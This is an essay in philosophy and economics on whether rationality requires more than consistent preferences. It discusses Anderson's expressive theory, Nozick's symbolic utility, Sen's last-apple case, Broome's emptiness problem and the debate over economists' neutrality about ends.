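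On this account, a person expresses an attitude by acting on the reasons it gives her. Anderson and Pildes illustrate this with a woman whose mother is in hospital. The daughter might stay away because she has a contagious illness, or because hospitals are unpleasant. She might also turn off the television because the programme is unpleasant. Only staying away from her mother to avoid unpleasantness seems wrong. The fault lies in treating that goal as a reason for that act, since staying away is fine if she is contagious, and avoiding unpleasantness is a good reason to turn off the television.

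On the thin theory, this daughter is rational if she consistently ranks her own comfort above the visit. On Anderson's theory, she acts irrationally if she loves her mother, because a loving daughter would not accept her own discomfort as a reason to stay away. Practical reason does not require anyone to love a particular person, but it does set standards for such attitudes. Anderson and Pildes think, for example, that it is irrational to befriend someone evil.

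Good intentions are not enough to meet the standard. Teenagers who honk a car horn late at night may only mean to call a friend outside, but their behaviour still expresses a lack of consideration for the neighbours, because they did not treat the neighbours' sleep as a reason to be quiet.

### People before outcomes

In expected-utility theory, a person ranks outcomes, and an action is worth choosing because of the outcomes it may produce. If she cares about her brother, this shows up as a preference for outcomes in which he does well. Anderson, by contrast, thinks it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things in them.

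One of Anderson's examples is an ugly bracelet that a woman cherishes because a friend gave it to her. If the two became enemies, it would make sense for her to stop cherishing the bracelet, even though it had not changed. Her wish to keep it depends on how she feels about her friend.

Consequences still matter on this view. Someone who ignored how her actions affected her friend would not care about him, so she could hardly be expressing friendship. Anderson and Pildes say their theory explains which consequences matter, namely those that would concern someone who cared about the people affected.

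Suppose a businessman offers the woman £10,000 never to speak to her friend again. A maximiser would compare a future with the friend to a future with the money and what it could buy. On Anderson's theory, she need not make this comparison. Friendship gives her reason to cancel a holiday when her friend is ill and to leave him alone when he wants a quiet evening, but a payment gives her no reason to drop him. If she calculated that the friendship was worth £12,000, she would turn the offer down, but her reason would suggest that she was not a good friend.

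The legal philosopher Joseph Raz goes further. According to Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, he holds that refusing and resenting such offers is part of being a friend, so someone who lacks these responses has some other kind of relationship. But a refusal does not show that friendship and money cannot be compared, since the woman might refuse because friendship is worth far more. Chang rejects the common assumption that the two are incomparable. Anderson's point about reasons still holds, because even if the two can be compared, a friend would not stay friends because of the result.

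The theory also does not imply that the woman must refuse in all circumstances. If the £10,000 would pay for an operation that her daughter needs, she can accept it out of love for her daughter. She would then be weighing what she owes to two people she loves rather than selling one of them.

Anderson used the theory to argue about what should be for sale. DuFord, in *Anderson, Elizabeth. Value in Ethics and Economics*, lists Anderson's main cases as commercial surrogate motherhood, the privatisation of public services, and cost-benefit analysis of environmental protection. In the environmental case, an economist might ask how much people would pay to keep a forest. Someone who regards the forest with awe may refuse to name a price, and on Anderson's theory her refusal can be a rational expression of how she values it. But the economist still has to advise a government with a limited budget,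 and he can't work out from people's refusals how much of that budget the forest should get.

### Choosing without a common scale

Two goods are incommensurable if no single scale measures the value of both. Anderson argues that it makes no sense to maximise the value of such goods, but she does not conclude that choices between them must be arbitrary. If two very different choices each make adequate sense of what a person values, the person can rationally make either.

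Suppose a violinist who loves her ageing father gets an offer from an orchestra abroad. She could accept, call him every week and fly home when he is ill, or she could stay near him and teach. Each choice expresses both her love for her father and her devotion to music, though in very different ways, so she can rationally make either. But moving abroad and never calling wouldn't adequately express her love, and she can rule that out without knowing how many concerts a visit to him is worth.

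Sen also allows the doctor in his example to choose either the war-zone hospital or staying near her parents, provided she has no better alternative. The violinist in Anderson's example instead asks whether a choice fits her attitudes, and she can do this even if she has no ranking of her options at all.

Anderson also thinks that what it makes sense to do now depends on what one has done before, so a promise the daughter made to her father last year would matter even if he has forgotten it. Nozick defends a related view against economists who advise people to ignore costs they can no longer recover. He says it can be reasonable for people to give weight to the effort they have already put into long-term projects, because these projects help define their sense of themselves.

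To decide whether an attitude is itself rational, a person has to try to make sense of it. The violinist might ask why she feels guilty each time she puts down the phone, and whether her father's situation justifies the guilt. Anderson thinks the violinist cannot settle this alone, because we can make sense of our own attitudes only from a point of view from which others can make sense of them too. If the violinist finds that she could not endorse an attitude from that point of view, she should try to change it.

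Piper lists the conditions Anderson places on the exchange of reasons that leads to this shared view. People must admit that their actual attitudes may always fall short of rational ones. They must treat one another as equally entitled to criticise, and may not exclude anyone competent to take part. They must apply reasons consistently and aim for agreement, starting from reasons they already share. They also need some way to introduce new reasons and question old ones.

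This lets Anderson criticize the man who counts blades of grass even though it bores him. His preference is coherent and informed, but he must also be able to tell others a story that gives the counting some point. "I want the total" barely does that. If he has no better answer, Anderson can call his aim irrational without a list of approved ends, although her verdict then depends on what other people can come to understand.

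### Nozick's symbolic utility

Nozick starts from ordinary decision theory, in which an action gets its utility from the outcomes it may cause. He suggests that an action can also get utility from what it symbolises. Freud's followers explained some compulsive handwashing by saying that washing stands for getting rid of guilt, and that the patient clings to it as if it had that effect. Men once risked their lives in duels because refusing to fight meant dishonour. Romantic gestures work in the same way, and few people would want to give them up.

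Symbolic actions can do harm, as the duels did. Nozick says some people might claim that minimum-wage laws symbolise helping the poor, and that voters therefore keep supporting them despite evidence that they don't help. He thinks a rational person would look for another action with nearly the same meaning and less harmful effects. A reformer who abolished the harmful policy without replacing it would take away something people value.

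He adds symbolic utility to a formula for the decision-value of an action A:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is causal expected utility, which weights each outcome by how likely the action is to bring it about. EEU is evidential expected utility, which weights each outcome by how likely it is given that the person performs the action, even if the action does not cause it. SU is symbolic utility. The three Ws are the weights given to these utilities, and a rational person chooses the action with the highest weighted total.

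The first two terms differ in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box. He has also put $1,000,000 in a second box if he predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing in it if he predicted that she would take both. Her choice cannot change what is already there, so causal expected utility is higher for taking both boxes, which brings her an extra $1,000 whatever the second box holds. But if he is right 99% of the time, people who take only the second box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, so evidential expected utility is higher for taking only the second box.

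Nozick noticed that people lose confidence in their own argument when the amount in the first box changes. Those who take both boxes hesitate if the first contains only $1, and those who take only the second hesitate if the first contains $900,000, although by their own reasoning they should still take one box at any amount below $980,000. He concluded that both kinds of reasoning have legitimate force, and that the weight given to each should reflect how much it has.

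The symbolic term can change a decision on which the other two agree. Nozick describes a prisoner's dilemma with these utilities for one of the players, whose partner faces the same choice:

| | The other cooperates | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 1,000 | 0 |
| She does not | 1,001 | 1 |

Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the other player will cooperate, and that her choice is no evidence about his. Causal and evidential expected utility are then the same, 500 if she cooperates and 501 if she does not. Suppose also that cooperating symbolises being a cooperative person, which has a symbolic utility of 10 for her, and that she uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

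| | Causal and evidential terms | Symbolic term | Decision-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 × 500 + 0.3 × 500 = 400 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 402 |
| Do not cooperate | 0.5 × 501 + 0.3 × 501 = 400.8 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 400.8 |

She cooperates only because of the symbolic term. If she thought the other player was 60% likely to do whatever she did, evidential expected utility alone would favor cooperating, at 600 compared with 401 for not cooperating.

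The formula can also favour refusing to cooperate, which Nozick points out might symbolise being rational and unsentimental. If that also had a symbolic utility of 10 for her, refusing would again score higher, by 402.8 to 402. He says we would need a further theory to decide which symbolic meanings are acceptable, as we would for preferences. He has no theory of the weights either, though he would welcome one. In the London Review of Books, Hacking compared this with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's proposal that each person choose a point on a continuum of methods for predicting the future, which Hacking considered a dead end.

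### Expression as one more thing to maximise

The two theories differ over the woman whom the businessman wants to pay to drop her friend. On Nozick's formula, loyalty may have so much symbolic utility for her that she turns down £10,000. But if her weights stay fixed and more money always brings her enough extra utility, some larger sum will outweigh that symbolic utility. On Anderson's theory, a larger offer still gives her no reason to end the friendship. Hacking imagined cynics complaining that symbolic utility would make our moral lives "more mercantile". He thought they misunderstood what rational choice theory is good for, but their complaint is close to Anderson's.

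A maximiser can reply that she can also value expression by counting it as an outcome. *Value and Friendship* (2014) explains that G. E. Moore, in his account of friendship, treated loving something good for its own sake as a further good. The paper extends this to wanting good things that do not yet exist and trying to bring them about. A maximiser could add such goods to her total, along with health and pleasure.

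Anderson and Pildes answer that expressing the right attitudes is not a goal. They compare the requirement to express them to the rules of grammar, which apply to each sentence a person utters but do not require her to maximise the number of grammatical sentences in the world. The difference matters when expressing the wrong attitude once would lead to more of the right attitudes elsewhere. If humiliating one pupil would shock two others into treating each other respectfully for the rest of the year, a teacher who wanted to maximise respect would have to do it, but a teacher who respects her pupils would not accept that as a reason to humiliate anyone.

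But a maximiser can adjust the goal by giving enormous weight to not humiliating anyone herself, now, instead of maximising the total amount of respect. She will then leave the pupil alone, as Anderson would want.

Anderson and Pildes's second answer is that this goal is the wrong one to have. People express benevolence by aiming at other people's good, not by aiming to be benevolent. A son who visits his mother in hospital so that he will have expressed his love is thinking about himself. The maximiser can reply that her formula ranks actions and need not be anyone's motive, so the son can visit for his mother's sake and still take the action that the formula ranks highest.

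This defends the formula well, but it gives up much of the original objection. If the maximiser describes outcomes so that the ranking always matches what a loving or respectful person would do, the ranking only records judgments about love and respect. It cannot explain why a contagious illness is a good reason to stay away from the hospital and unpleasantness is a bad one. Anderson at least tries to explain this, starting with what the son's mother means to him.

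Nozick has his own reasons for not treating symbolic utility as part of the outcomes. What an action symbolises depends on the alternatives. Cooperating shows that someone is a cooperative person partly because she could have done slightly better by refusing. Symbolic utility also need not shrink in proportion to probability. For a man who enters a raffle with a one-in-ten chance of winning an engagement ring, entering does not have a tenth of the symbolic value of proposing. Nozick suggests that certainty may itself have symbolic value, which could explain why many people in choices like Allais's prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery that pays slightly more on average.

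*Nozick, Ramsey, and symbolic utility* (2008) supports keeping symbolic utility as a separate term by comparing it with an idea of Frank Ramsey's. Ramsey proposed measuring how much a person wants a prize by offering her bets on events she does not care about in themselves. If she does care about the event, as a fan cares whether her team wins, her bets reflect both that concern and her desire for the prize. The article argues that symbolic utility is therefore part of what theorists use to construct expected utility, and cannot be reduced to expected utility.

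### What makes an attitude rational

Anderson's theory also needs a way to distinguish rational attitudes from irrational ones. Piper argues that Anderson's phrase "makes sense" can mean either that we can understand how someone came to have an attitude or that the person has a reason for it. If a terrier bit a man when he was four, his fear of dogs makes sense in the first way, but this does not show that he has any reason to fear the next dog he meets. Anderson often uses the phrase in the first sense, but she needs the second to judge attitudes.

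Piper also thinks Anderson ties attitudes too closely to social rules for expressing them. Anderson had written that a person can value something in a particular way only in a society with norms for doing so. Piper describes a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to an expensive restaurant and gives her a small jewel box. She expects a ring and finds a ceramic clown pin. The advertiser wants viewers to think the man should have sent flowers. But the man may have meant that he loves the clown in her, and had no accepted way to express that. He can value her in this way even if his gift fails to convey it.

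Anderson herself says that a society can lack the norms its members need, and that they should then invent some. Piper points out that people must therefore be able to have an attitude before any norm for expressing it exists. Anderson could accept this and still say that shared norms help determine whether an action expresses the attitude adequately. On this view, the man with the clown pin loves the woman but has chosen a poor way to show it.

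Piper describes an outsider who is a harder case for Anderson. He has lived in three communities and been an outcast in all of them, and he knows each better than its members do. They think loneliness and facing death count against a way of life, while he thinks they count in its favour. He doubts that he could get them to understand this and sees no point in trying. Piper still thinks the outsider's values are rational, because he can explain them by his experiences, give them as reasons for what he does, and hold them without contradicting himself.

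Piper is right that people can have good reasons that nobody around them accepts. Otherwise no reformer could be rational until she had persuaded others. But Piper's own conditions for rational values are very weak. Victor, who wants the town's children to fall ill, might trace this wish to a miserable childhood, give it as his reason for opposing vaccines, and be perfectly coherent. Piper accepts that rational values may be morally unacceptable, so she can call Victor's values rational. Anderson cannot do the same without losing most of what separates her theory from the thin theory.

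A review in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, which has the same title as Anderson's book, *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995), criticizes her from the opposite side. It argues that her account of rationality as a dialogue cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies, though this also lets the theory reflect how complex racism is. The difficulty could arise because people in a racist society have well-understood ways of showing contempt, and many of them find one another's contempt intelligible.

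Anderson can answer that the people racists despise must have an equal say in the exchange of reasons. That would show that much racism rests on falsehoods or double standards. But a racist who agreed to those terms would already have given up much of his racism, and one who refused could deny that the people he despises are competent to take part. If Anderson insisted that he ought to treat them as equals, she would be asking him to accept a value he rejects, as critics do with the bored grass counter.

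## Whether consistency means anything without judgments about ends

Anderson and Nozick think a theory of rationality needs more than consistency. A defender of the thin theory can reply that consistency is at least a standard everyone can apply without agreeing about what is worth wanting. But Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what she is trying to do, and the philosopher John Broome argued that we also have to judge which differences between outcomes are worth caring about. If Broome is right, the thin theory rules out nothing without the kind of judgment it was meant to avoid.

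### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. When the fruit basket reaches her with one apple left, she takes nothing. If it had held two, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the other, and let C(S) be what she chooses from the options in S. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, write her choices like this:

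C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

These choices violate Chernoff's condition, one of the weakest requirements of consistency in the theory of choice. If someone chooses x and rejects y, adding options to the menu may lead her to choose a new one, but it should not lead her to choose y. No utility function fits the guest's choices, because the first requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x).

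The inconsistency disappears once we know that she thinks it rude to take the last apple. She ranks taking an apple when another is left first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third, and both times she chooses the best available option. Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because we can assess choices for consistency only by referring to something else, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Conversely, a guest who shares her view of manners but absent-mindedly takes an apple both times satisfies Chernoff's condition but fails by his own standards.

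Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the apple case from cases in which the menu gives people information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a waiter offers a diner steak or fish, and the diner orders fish. When the waiter mentions that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, the diner switches to steak, because he believes that only good restaurants serve snails and only good restaurants can cook a steak. The thin theory can treat this as a change of belief. The dinner guest, however, learns nothing about the first apple from seeing a second. The second apple makes it polite to take the first, and nobody can describe her concern without mentioning what else is in the basket.

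Economists can revise the theory to allow for such concerns. Bossert and Suzumura add a list of the options that a norm prohibits on each menu. Here the norm prohibits only y, and only when the menu is {x, y}. A person's choices count as rational if some ranking makes each choice the best of the permitted options. The guest passes this test, since she can rank y above x and still take nothing when y is prohibited. If the norm is fixed in advance, some patterns of choice still fail the test. For example, someone who follows the same norm but takes nothing from a basket of two apples and one apple from a basket of three would fail.

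But Bossert and Suzumura put no limit on which norms can go on the list, although they don't think every norm is desirable. An observer who can pick the norm after seeing the choices can therefore rationalise anything. If a person takes one option from each menu, the observer can suppose a norm that prohibits all the others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer a different revision, which treats taking an apple from one basket and taking it from another as different options when the difference matters to the chooser. They say that revisions like these remove the inconsistency but that Sen's point still holds, because we have to know someone's motives to judge whether a consistency condition is reasonable for her.

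Sen's argument is a serious problem for Samuelson's project of defining preferences by choices, but a much smaller one for Elster's thin theory, which starts from a person's desires and beliefs. An economist can ask the guest about her manners and take her answer into account without judging them.

### Maurice's holidays

Broome made his argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and in an essay, *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), which reprints the essay, he says that it uses decision theory to state precisely the idea that reason can assess means but not ends, and to show that nobody can sustain that idea. Broome's moderate Humean thinks that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another, which is roughly the thin theory, while his extreme Humean thinks that even inconsistent preferences are rational.

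Broome's example is Maurice, who chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. Writing H, R and M for the three options, we get a cycle:

H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

Maurice has an explanation, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward. Staying at home instead of going to Rome has no such drawback. So he counts staying at home as two outcomes. Let Hr be staying at home having refused Rome, and Hm staying at home having refused mountaineering. His ranking is then

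Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm

The cycle is gone, and each of his choices gives him the better of the two outcomes he can have.

Anyone else can do the same, so this is less harmless than it seems. For example, the academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A can describe each contract by the one she turned down to get it.

| Choice | What she takes | What she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, having refused B | B, having refused A |
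| B or C | B, having refused C | C, having refused B |
| C or A | C, having refused A | A, having refused C |

The table contains six different outcomes, and none appears in more than one row. Transitivity restricts a person's choices only when those choices share outcomes, as when she compares x with y and then y with z. If she describes her options this finely, no set of pairwise choices can violate transitivity. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

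Solving this problem requires ruling out some of these distinctions, and Broome suggests two ways to do so. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to count them as different anyway, but require people to be indifferent between them unless such a difference exists. If it is unreasonable to care about looking like a coward, Maurice is irrational on both approaches. On the first, Hr and Hm are the same outcome, so the cycle returns. On the second, he has to be indifferent between Hr and Hm, but he ranks Hr above Hm. If it is reasonable to care about looking like a coward, which Broome leaves open, both approaches allow his preferences.

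A moderate Humean can't accept either solution, because each rules out a preference on the ground that nothing makes it reasonable. Without either, she has to admit that consistency doesn't restrict what people choose. Broome writes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

Money-pump arguments also depend on a judgment about ends. The academic who pays $60 to get her original contract back can say that having A after giving up B for it is a different outcome from having had A all along, and that she was glad to pay for the difference. A critic can call this a loss only by saying that the difference isn't worth caring about, which is the same kind of judgment as Gustafsson's about avoiding exploitation.

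Even if Broome is right, a theory of rationality needs only limited judgments about ends. His argument requires no ranking of ends, only that some differences are not worth caring about, like the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday for the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Victor, who wants the town's children to fall ill, and the man who counts blades of grass can be consistent without unusual descriptions of their options, so the argument gives a critic no new objection to either.

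### Preferences nobody could act on

The philosopher James Dreier, who finds the Humean view very attractive, tried to save it in *Rational preference* (1996). He would ask Maurice whether he would rather stay at home having refused Rome than go mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice this choice, because if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, he would have refused mountaineering, not Rome. But he can still think about it. According to Mamou, Dreier holds that Maurice's choices are rational if he has this preference because he cares about what he refuses, and irrational if he never noticed the cycle or noticed it and didn't care.

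This makes transitivity a real requirement again. If Maurice prefers Hr to R, R to M, and M to Hm, he must also prefer Hr to Hm. If he says on reflection that being at home is the same to him whatever he has turned down, he contradicts himself, and a critic can point this out without taking a view on whether cowardice matters.

Dreier's reply depends on what a preference is. An economist who defines preferences by choices can't use it, because Maurice could never face a choice between Hr and Hm. The reply works if preferences are all-things-considered rankings, as Hausman thinks they are.

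Broome can also answer that whatever Maurice chooses, some set of imaginary preferences would make his choices consistent. That is true, but the thin theory already had a similar limitation. We can't call a man incoherent for drinking petrol until we know whether he believes it is gin, and we can't call Maurice incoherent until we know how he ranks outcomes he could never choose between. Dreier's reply therefore preserves neutrality about ends completely, but it means we can't find inconsistency from choices alone.

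Mamou objects that Dreier asks the wrong question. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick.

| | What depends on the option refused | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice | Staying at home | Home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused mountaineering |
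| Mauricette | Going to Rome | Rome, having refused mountaineering ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome, having refused home |

Mauricette seems as rational as Maurice, but she fails Dreier's test because she prefers mountaineering to staying at home, whatever she refused in order to stay. Mamou also imagines Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she happens to like mountaineering less than staying at home after refusing Rome. Alanis passes the test because of this preference, even though it does not explain her choices.

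These cases show that a single question isn't enough. Dreier could instead require that all of a person's preferences fit together, including those she could never act on. Maurice and Mauricette would both pass, and so would Alanis if the rest of her preferences fitted. The thin theory has no reason to exclude her, since it doesn't require her preferences to have any particular explanation. Mamou thinks this requirement is too demanding, because people would have to compare a great many imaginary options before they could claim to be rational. But a person can have consistent preferences without having checked them, just as she can have consistent beliefs without having compared every pair.

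### The properties people care about

Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, starts from the reasons people have for their preferences. Mamou illustrates Pettit's view with the example of John, who wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. One property of the evening attracts him and another puts him off. Pettit thinks that properties like these are what move people, and that decision theorists need them to say when two outcomes are the same. They therefore have to rely on folk psychology, the ordinary practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. On this view, Maurice can distinguish two ways of staying at home because only one has a property he dislikes, making him look like a coward.

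The appeal to properties helps with the emptiness problem, although Pettit was not trying to answer Broome and Mamou is not convinced that decision theorists have to rely on folk psychology. A property that someone really cares about will usually affect her other choices. Suppose a friend invites Maurice to go mountaineering in a message nobody else will see. If he is only afraid of looking like a coward, he should stay at home. He should also worry about refusing to swim in a cold lake while others watch. If he does neither, we have reason to doubt his explanation. We learn something about Maurice from a new description only if it has consequences beyond the choices it was meant to explain. The same is true of the unmeasured skills that could rescue Stigler and Becker's postulate.

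The academic is a harder case. "Having refused B" is also a property of an outcome, and she may say that she cares about it for its own sake. We would probably doubt her, because people rarely have such desires and she has an obvious motive for claiming one. This doubt is compatible with neutrality because it concerns her psychology. But if she is sincere, and shows the same concern whenever she chooses between jobs, flats or sandwiches, folk psychology gives no factual reason to deny that she has the desire. A critic who still refuses to count the outcomes as different must think that the desire makes no sense, which is a judgment about ends.

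Pettit's proposal is compatible with neutrality about ends as long as we use folk psychology only to find out what people care about, and not to decide what they could intelligibly care about. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because we often work out what people want by asking what it would make sense for them to want.

### Who decides how to describe a choice

Mamou himself replies that Broome expects too much of decision theory. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, describing the outcomes only as sums of money assumes that the bettor doesn't also enjoy looking at red balls. Mamou thinks that every description of a decision similarly assumes that it includes everything the person cares about. Maurice is irrational if R, M and H fully describe his options, but rational if a full description needs both Hr and Hm. He cannot claim that both descriptions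 are right, and decision theorists cannot tell him which one is. Mamou therefore thinks that the moderate Humean neither accepts nor rejects Broome's restrictions, because her view applies only after someone has described the options. He proposes a separate theory of representation for describing them.

He illustrates the need for one with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and asked them to choose between programmes:

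- Under A, 200 people will be saved. Under B, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.
- Under C, 400 people will die. Under D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

People usually preferred A to B and D to C. Theorists call this inconsistent because they take A to be the same programme as C, and B the same as D. Mamou points out that equating them assumes people care only about how many live and die, and see no difference between being saved and not dying.

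A neutral theorist can defend that assumption more easily than Mamou suggests. If 600 people are at risk and 200 are saved, then 400 die, so A and C describe the same result in different words. She can count them as one outcome without deciding what is worth caring about. But this reasoning doesn't apply to Maurice, because refusing Rome and refusing mountaineering are different events. A rule that treats outcomes as the same only when they are factually identical therefore doesn't solve the emptiness problem.

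Mamou also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem. Jeffrey treats options and outcomes alike as propositions, and the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the more specific ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If C is the proposition that Maurice looks like a coward, then

Des(H) = Des(H & C) × P(C | H) + Des(H & not-C) × P(not-C | H)

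Suppose staying at home is worth 2 to Maurice if he looks like a coward and 10 if he doesn't, Rome is worth 8 and mountaineering 5. If he thinks he is equally likely to look like a coward or not, staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so he ranks Rome first, home second and mountaineering third, with no cycle. But when he chooses, he knows what he is refusing, so staying at home is worth either 10 or 2. The formula gives the value of a vague description from the values of more precise ones, but it does not settle whether he may value the more precise ones differently, which was Broome's question.

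Mamou is right that the axioms contain no rule for describing options, but this shows only that the formal theory is neutral about ends. Judging whether Maurice is rational also requires a theory of representation, which specifies how his options may be described. If he may use any description he likes, his choices can never be inconsistent. If he must use the one that fits what he actually cares about, the result is close to Dreier's and Pettit's views, and neutrality survives. If only differences worth caring about may distinguish options, Broome is right that consistency depends on judgments about ends, although those judgments enter when options are described, before the axioms are applied. Mamou concedes that he has not ruled out this last possibility.

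There may also be no complete description for such a theory to use. In a blog post on his book, *Rational Powers in Action II*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum discusses Mary, who prefers apples to pears. She might still choose a perfect pear over a dry, tasteless apple, so someone might say that she really prefers a good apple to a good pear. Tenenbaum thinks that however precisely we specify her preference, somebody can find a case that fits the description in which she would prefer the opposite. If so, decision theorists can't simply assume a description that includes everything relevant. Defenders of the thin theory can answer that they need only a description detailed enough for the choice Mary faces, and that Mary can say whether it leaves out anything important. Mary would still have to decide what is important.

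Economists who test people for consistency make the same kind of decision about how to describe outcomes. The imagined student in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, who gave away more tokens when giving was expensive, counts as inconsistent only because the test treats the same division of points as the same outcome whatever the gift cost her. But she might think a gift is worth making only if it costs the giver something. Then 32 points given at a real sacrifice and 32 points given at little cost are different outcomes to her, and she has not contradicted herself. The economists' assumption is probably right about most students, and because it concerns what people do care about, they can make it without judging anyone's ends. But to call this student irrational, they would have to ask her why she gave what she did. If she sincerely offered this explanation, they could object only by saying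 that the cost of a gift shouldn't matter to her.

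## Whether economists' neutrality is a working method or a claim about reason

An economist who declines to say whether a student should care what her gifts cost may hold any of three beliefs:

- Economists do not need to assess people's ends in order to do their work.
- Economists have no means of assessing them.
- Nobody can assess them by reasoning, because reason has no bearing on final aims.

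Only the last is about reason, and the other two do not establish it. A locksmith can fit a lock without knowing whether the contents of the room are worth protecting, but the question may still have an answer. Similarly, economists do not need to assess ends, but to infer that reason cannot assess them, we would have to assume that economists would need such assessments if they were possible. People act on what they believe about their ends, whether or not it is true, like the buyers in Robbins's example of pork. We therefore cannot defend the assumption by saying that people would act on the correct assessments and that nobody could predict behaviour without knowing them.

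Economists observe choices and work out the consequences of assumptions. These methods cannot settle whether an end is worth having, but it does not follow that reason cannot. The same methods cannot identify the composer of an unsigned sonata, though a musicologist might. Concluding that reason cannot judge ends requires the further premise that no other method can, which is a philosophical claim that no finding about markets supports.

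"Reason" is also ambiguous. In *Practical reason*, Broome separates rationality, which depends only on a person's state of mind, from what her reasons require, which can also depend on the outside world. A man who mistakes petrol for gin may be rational to drink it, even though he has a reason not to. So "reason cannot assess ends" may mean that no end makes a person irrational, or that there is never a reason for or against having an end. Someone who accepts only the first claim can say that Victor, who wants the town's children to fall ill, is rational but has strong reasons to want something else.

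### Robbins on facts and values

Robbins thought that economics and ethics could be associated only by "mere juxtaposition". Mongin finds two arguments for this in Robbins's *Essay*. One is Weber's case for studying the means to people's ends without judging the ends. The other is Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

By Hume's principle, an economist cannot derive a value judgment from facts alone. But she can assume that a society with full employment is better than one without, add some facts, and work out what follows. The principle shows her how to keep values out of economics, not whether she should. Mongin adds that the principle, when stated precisely in logic, is not especially about values. He borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Pigden: apart from trivial cases, a conclusion about hedgehogs cannot follow from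 premises that do not mention hedgehogs. This is no reason for zoologists to avoid studying hedgehogs, and Hume's principle is likewise no reason for economists to avoid value judgments.

Mongin objects that the argument from Weber concerns ends, whereas economists work with preferences, which contain more information. To work out how Crusoe would divide his wood, an economist needs to know how Crusoe ranks the possible combinations of fence, fire and wood used up. People who ask for advice rarely supply such a ranking.

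Suppose a finance minister says she prefers 4% unemployment and a deficit of 6% of national income to 5% unemployment and a 4% deficit, and prefers that combination to 6% unemployment and a 3% deficit. Her adviser infers by transitivity that she prefers the first combination to the third. Mongin thinks that an adviser arguably makes a value judgment each time he uses such a principle to fill in a ranking. If the adviser defends transitivity with a money-pump argument, he assumes that one of the minister's ends is to avoid losing money.

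This is a good objection to an adviser who completes the ranking himself, but an adviser could ask the minister instead. If she says she prefers the last combination to the first, he can report that her preferences form a cycle and leave her to decide what to change. He gives up neutrality only if he corrects her answer.

According to Mongin, Robbins needed a further premise, that people cannot investigate value judgments rationally because such judgments only express feelings. Logical positivists developed this view, called emotivism, at about the time of the *Essay*. Robbins came close to it when he wrote that a disagreement about ends "is a case of thy blood or mine" unless the parties agree to live and let live. Mongin replies that few philosophers now accept emotivism, and that even those who do would probably deny that it rules out rational discussion of values. Whether or not Mongin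 is right about that, Robbins's conclusion depends on an ethical theory he did not defend.

It would also have excluded work that economists were already doing. In 1938 Abram Bergson studied the principle, now named after Pareto, that a change is an improvement if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the old situation. He called this a value judgment and worked out its consequences as part of economics. Samuelson agreed that economics had room for such work. Robbins later acknowledged the principle's importance but assigned it to political economy.

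### Prediction without psychology

The best defence of neutrality as a method does not need emotivism. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, we can predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given the position of its neighbours. The fact that leaves do not seek anything does not make the prediction worse. An expert billiard player makes his shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, and firms set their output as if they had calculated the most profitable level. Friedman added that a firm would tend to lose money and disappear if its habits, whatever their source, led it far from that level.

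On this reading, the thin theory makes no claim about reason. If the leaves are densest in the shade, the hypothesis is wrong, but nobody would call the leaves irrational. Likewise, an economist who finds that shoppers have cyclical preferences has learned that her model predicts badly, and has no grounds for criticising the shoppers. Friedman's argument is also weaker for shoppers than for firms, because cyclical preferences do not usually force people out of the market as losses force out firms.

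Friedman went further in an aside. He thought most disagreements about economic policy in the West came from different predictions. Supporters and opponents of the minimum wage, for example, both want people to earn a living wage but disagree about how many would lose their jobs. He contrasted these disagreements with differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight". This claim is close to Robbins's remark about blood, and the argument about leaves and billiards doesn't support it.

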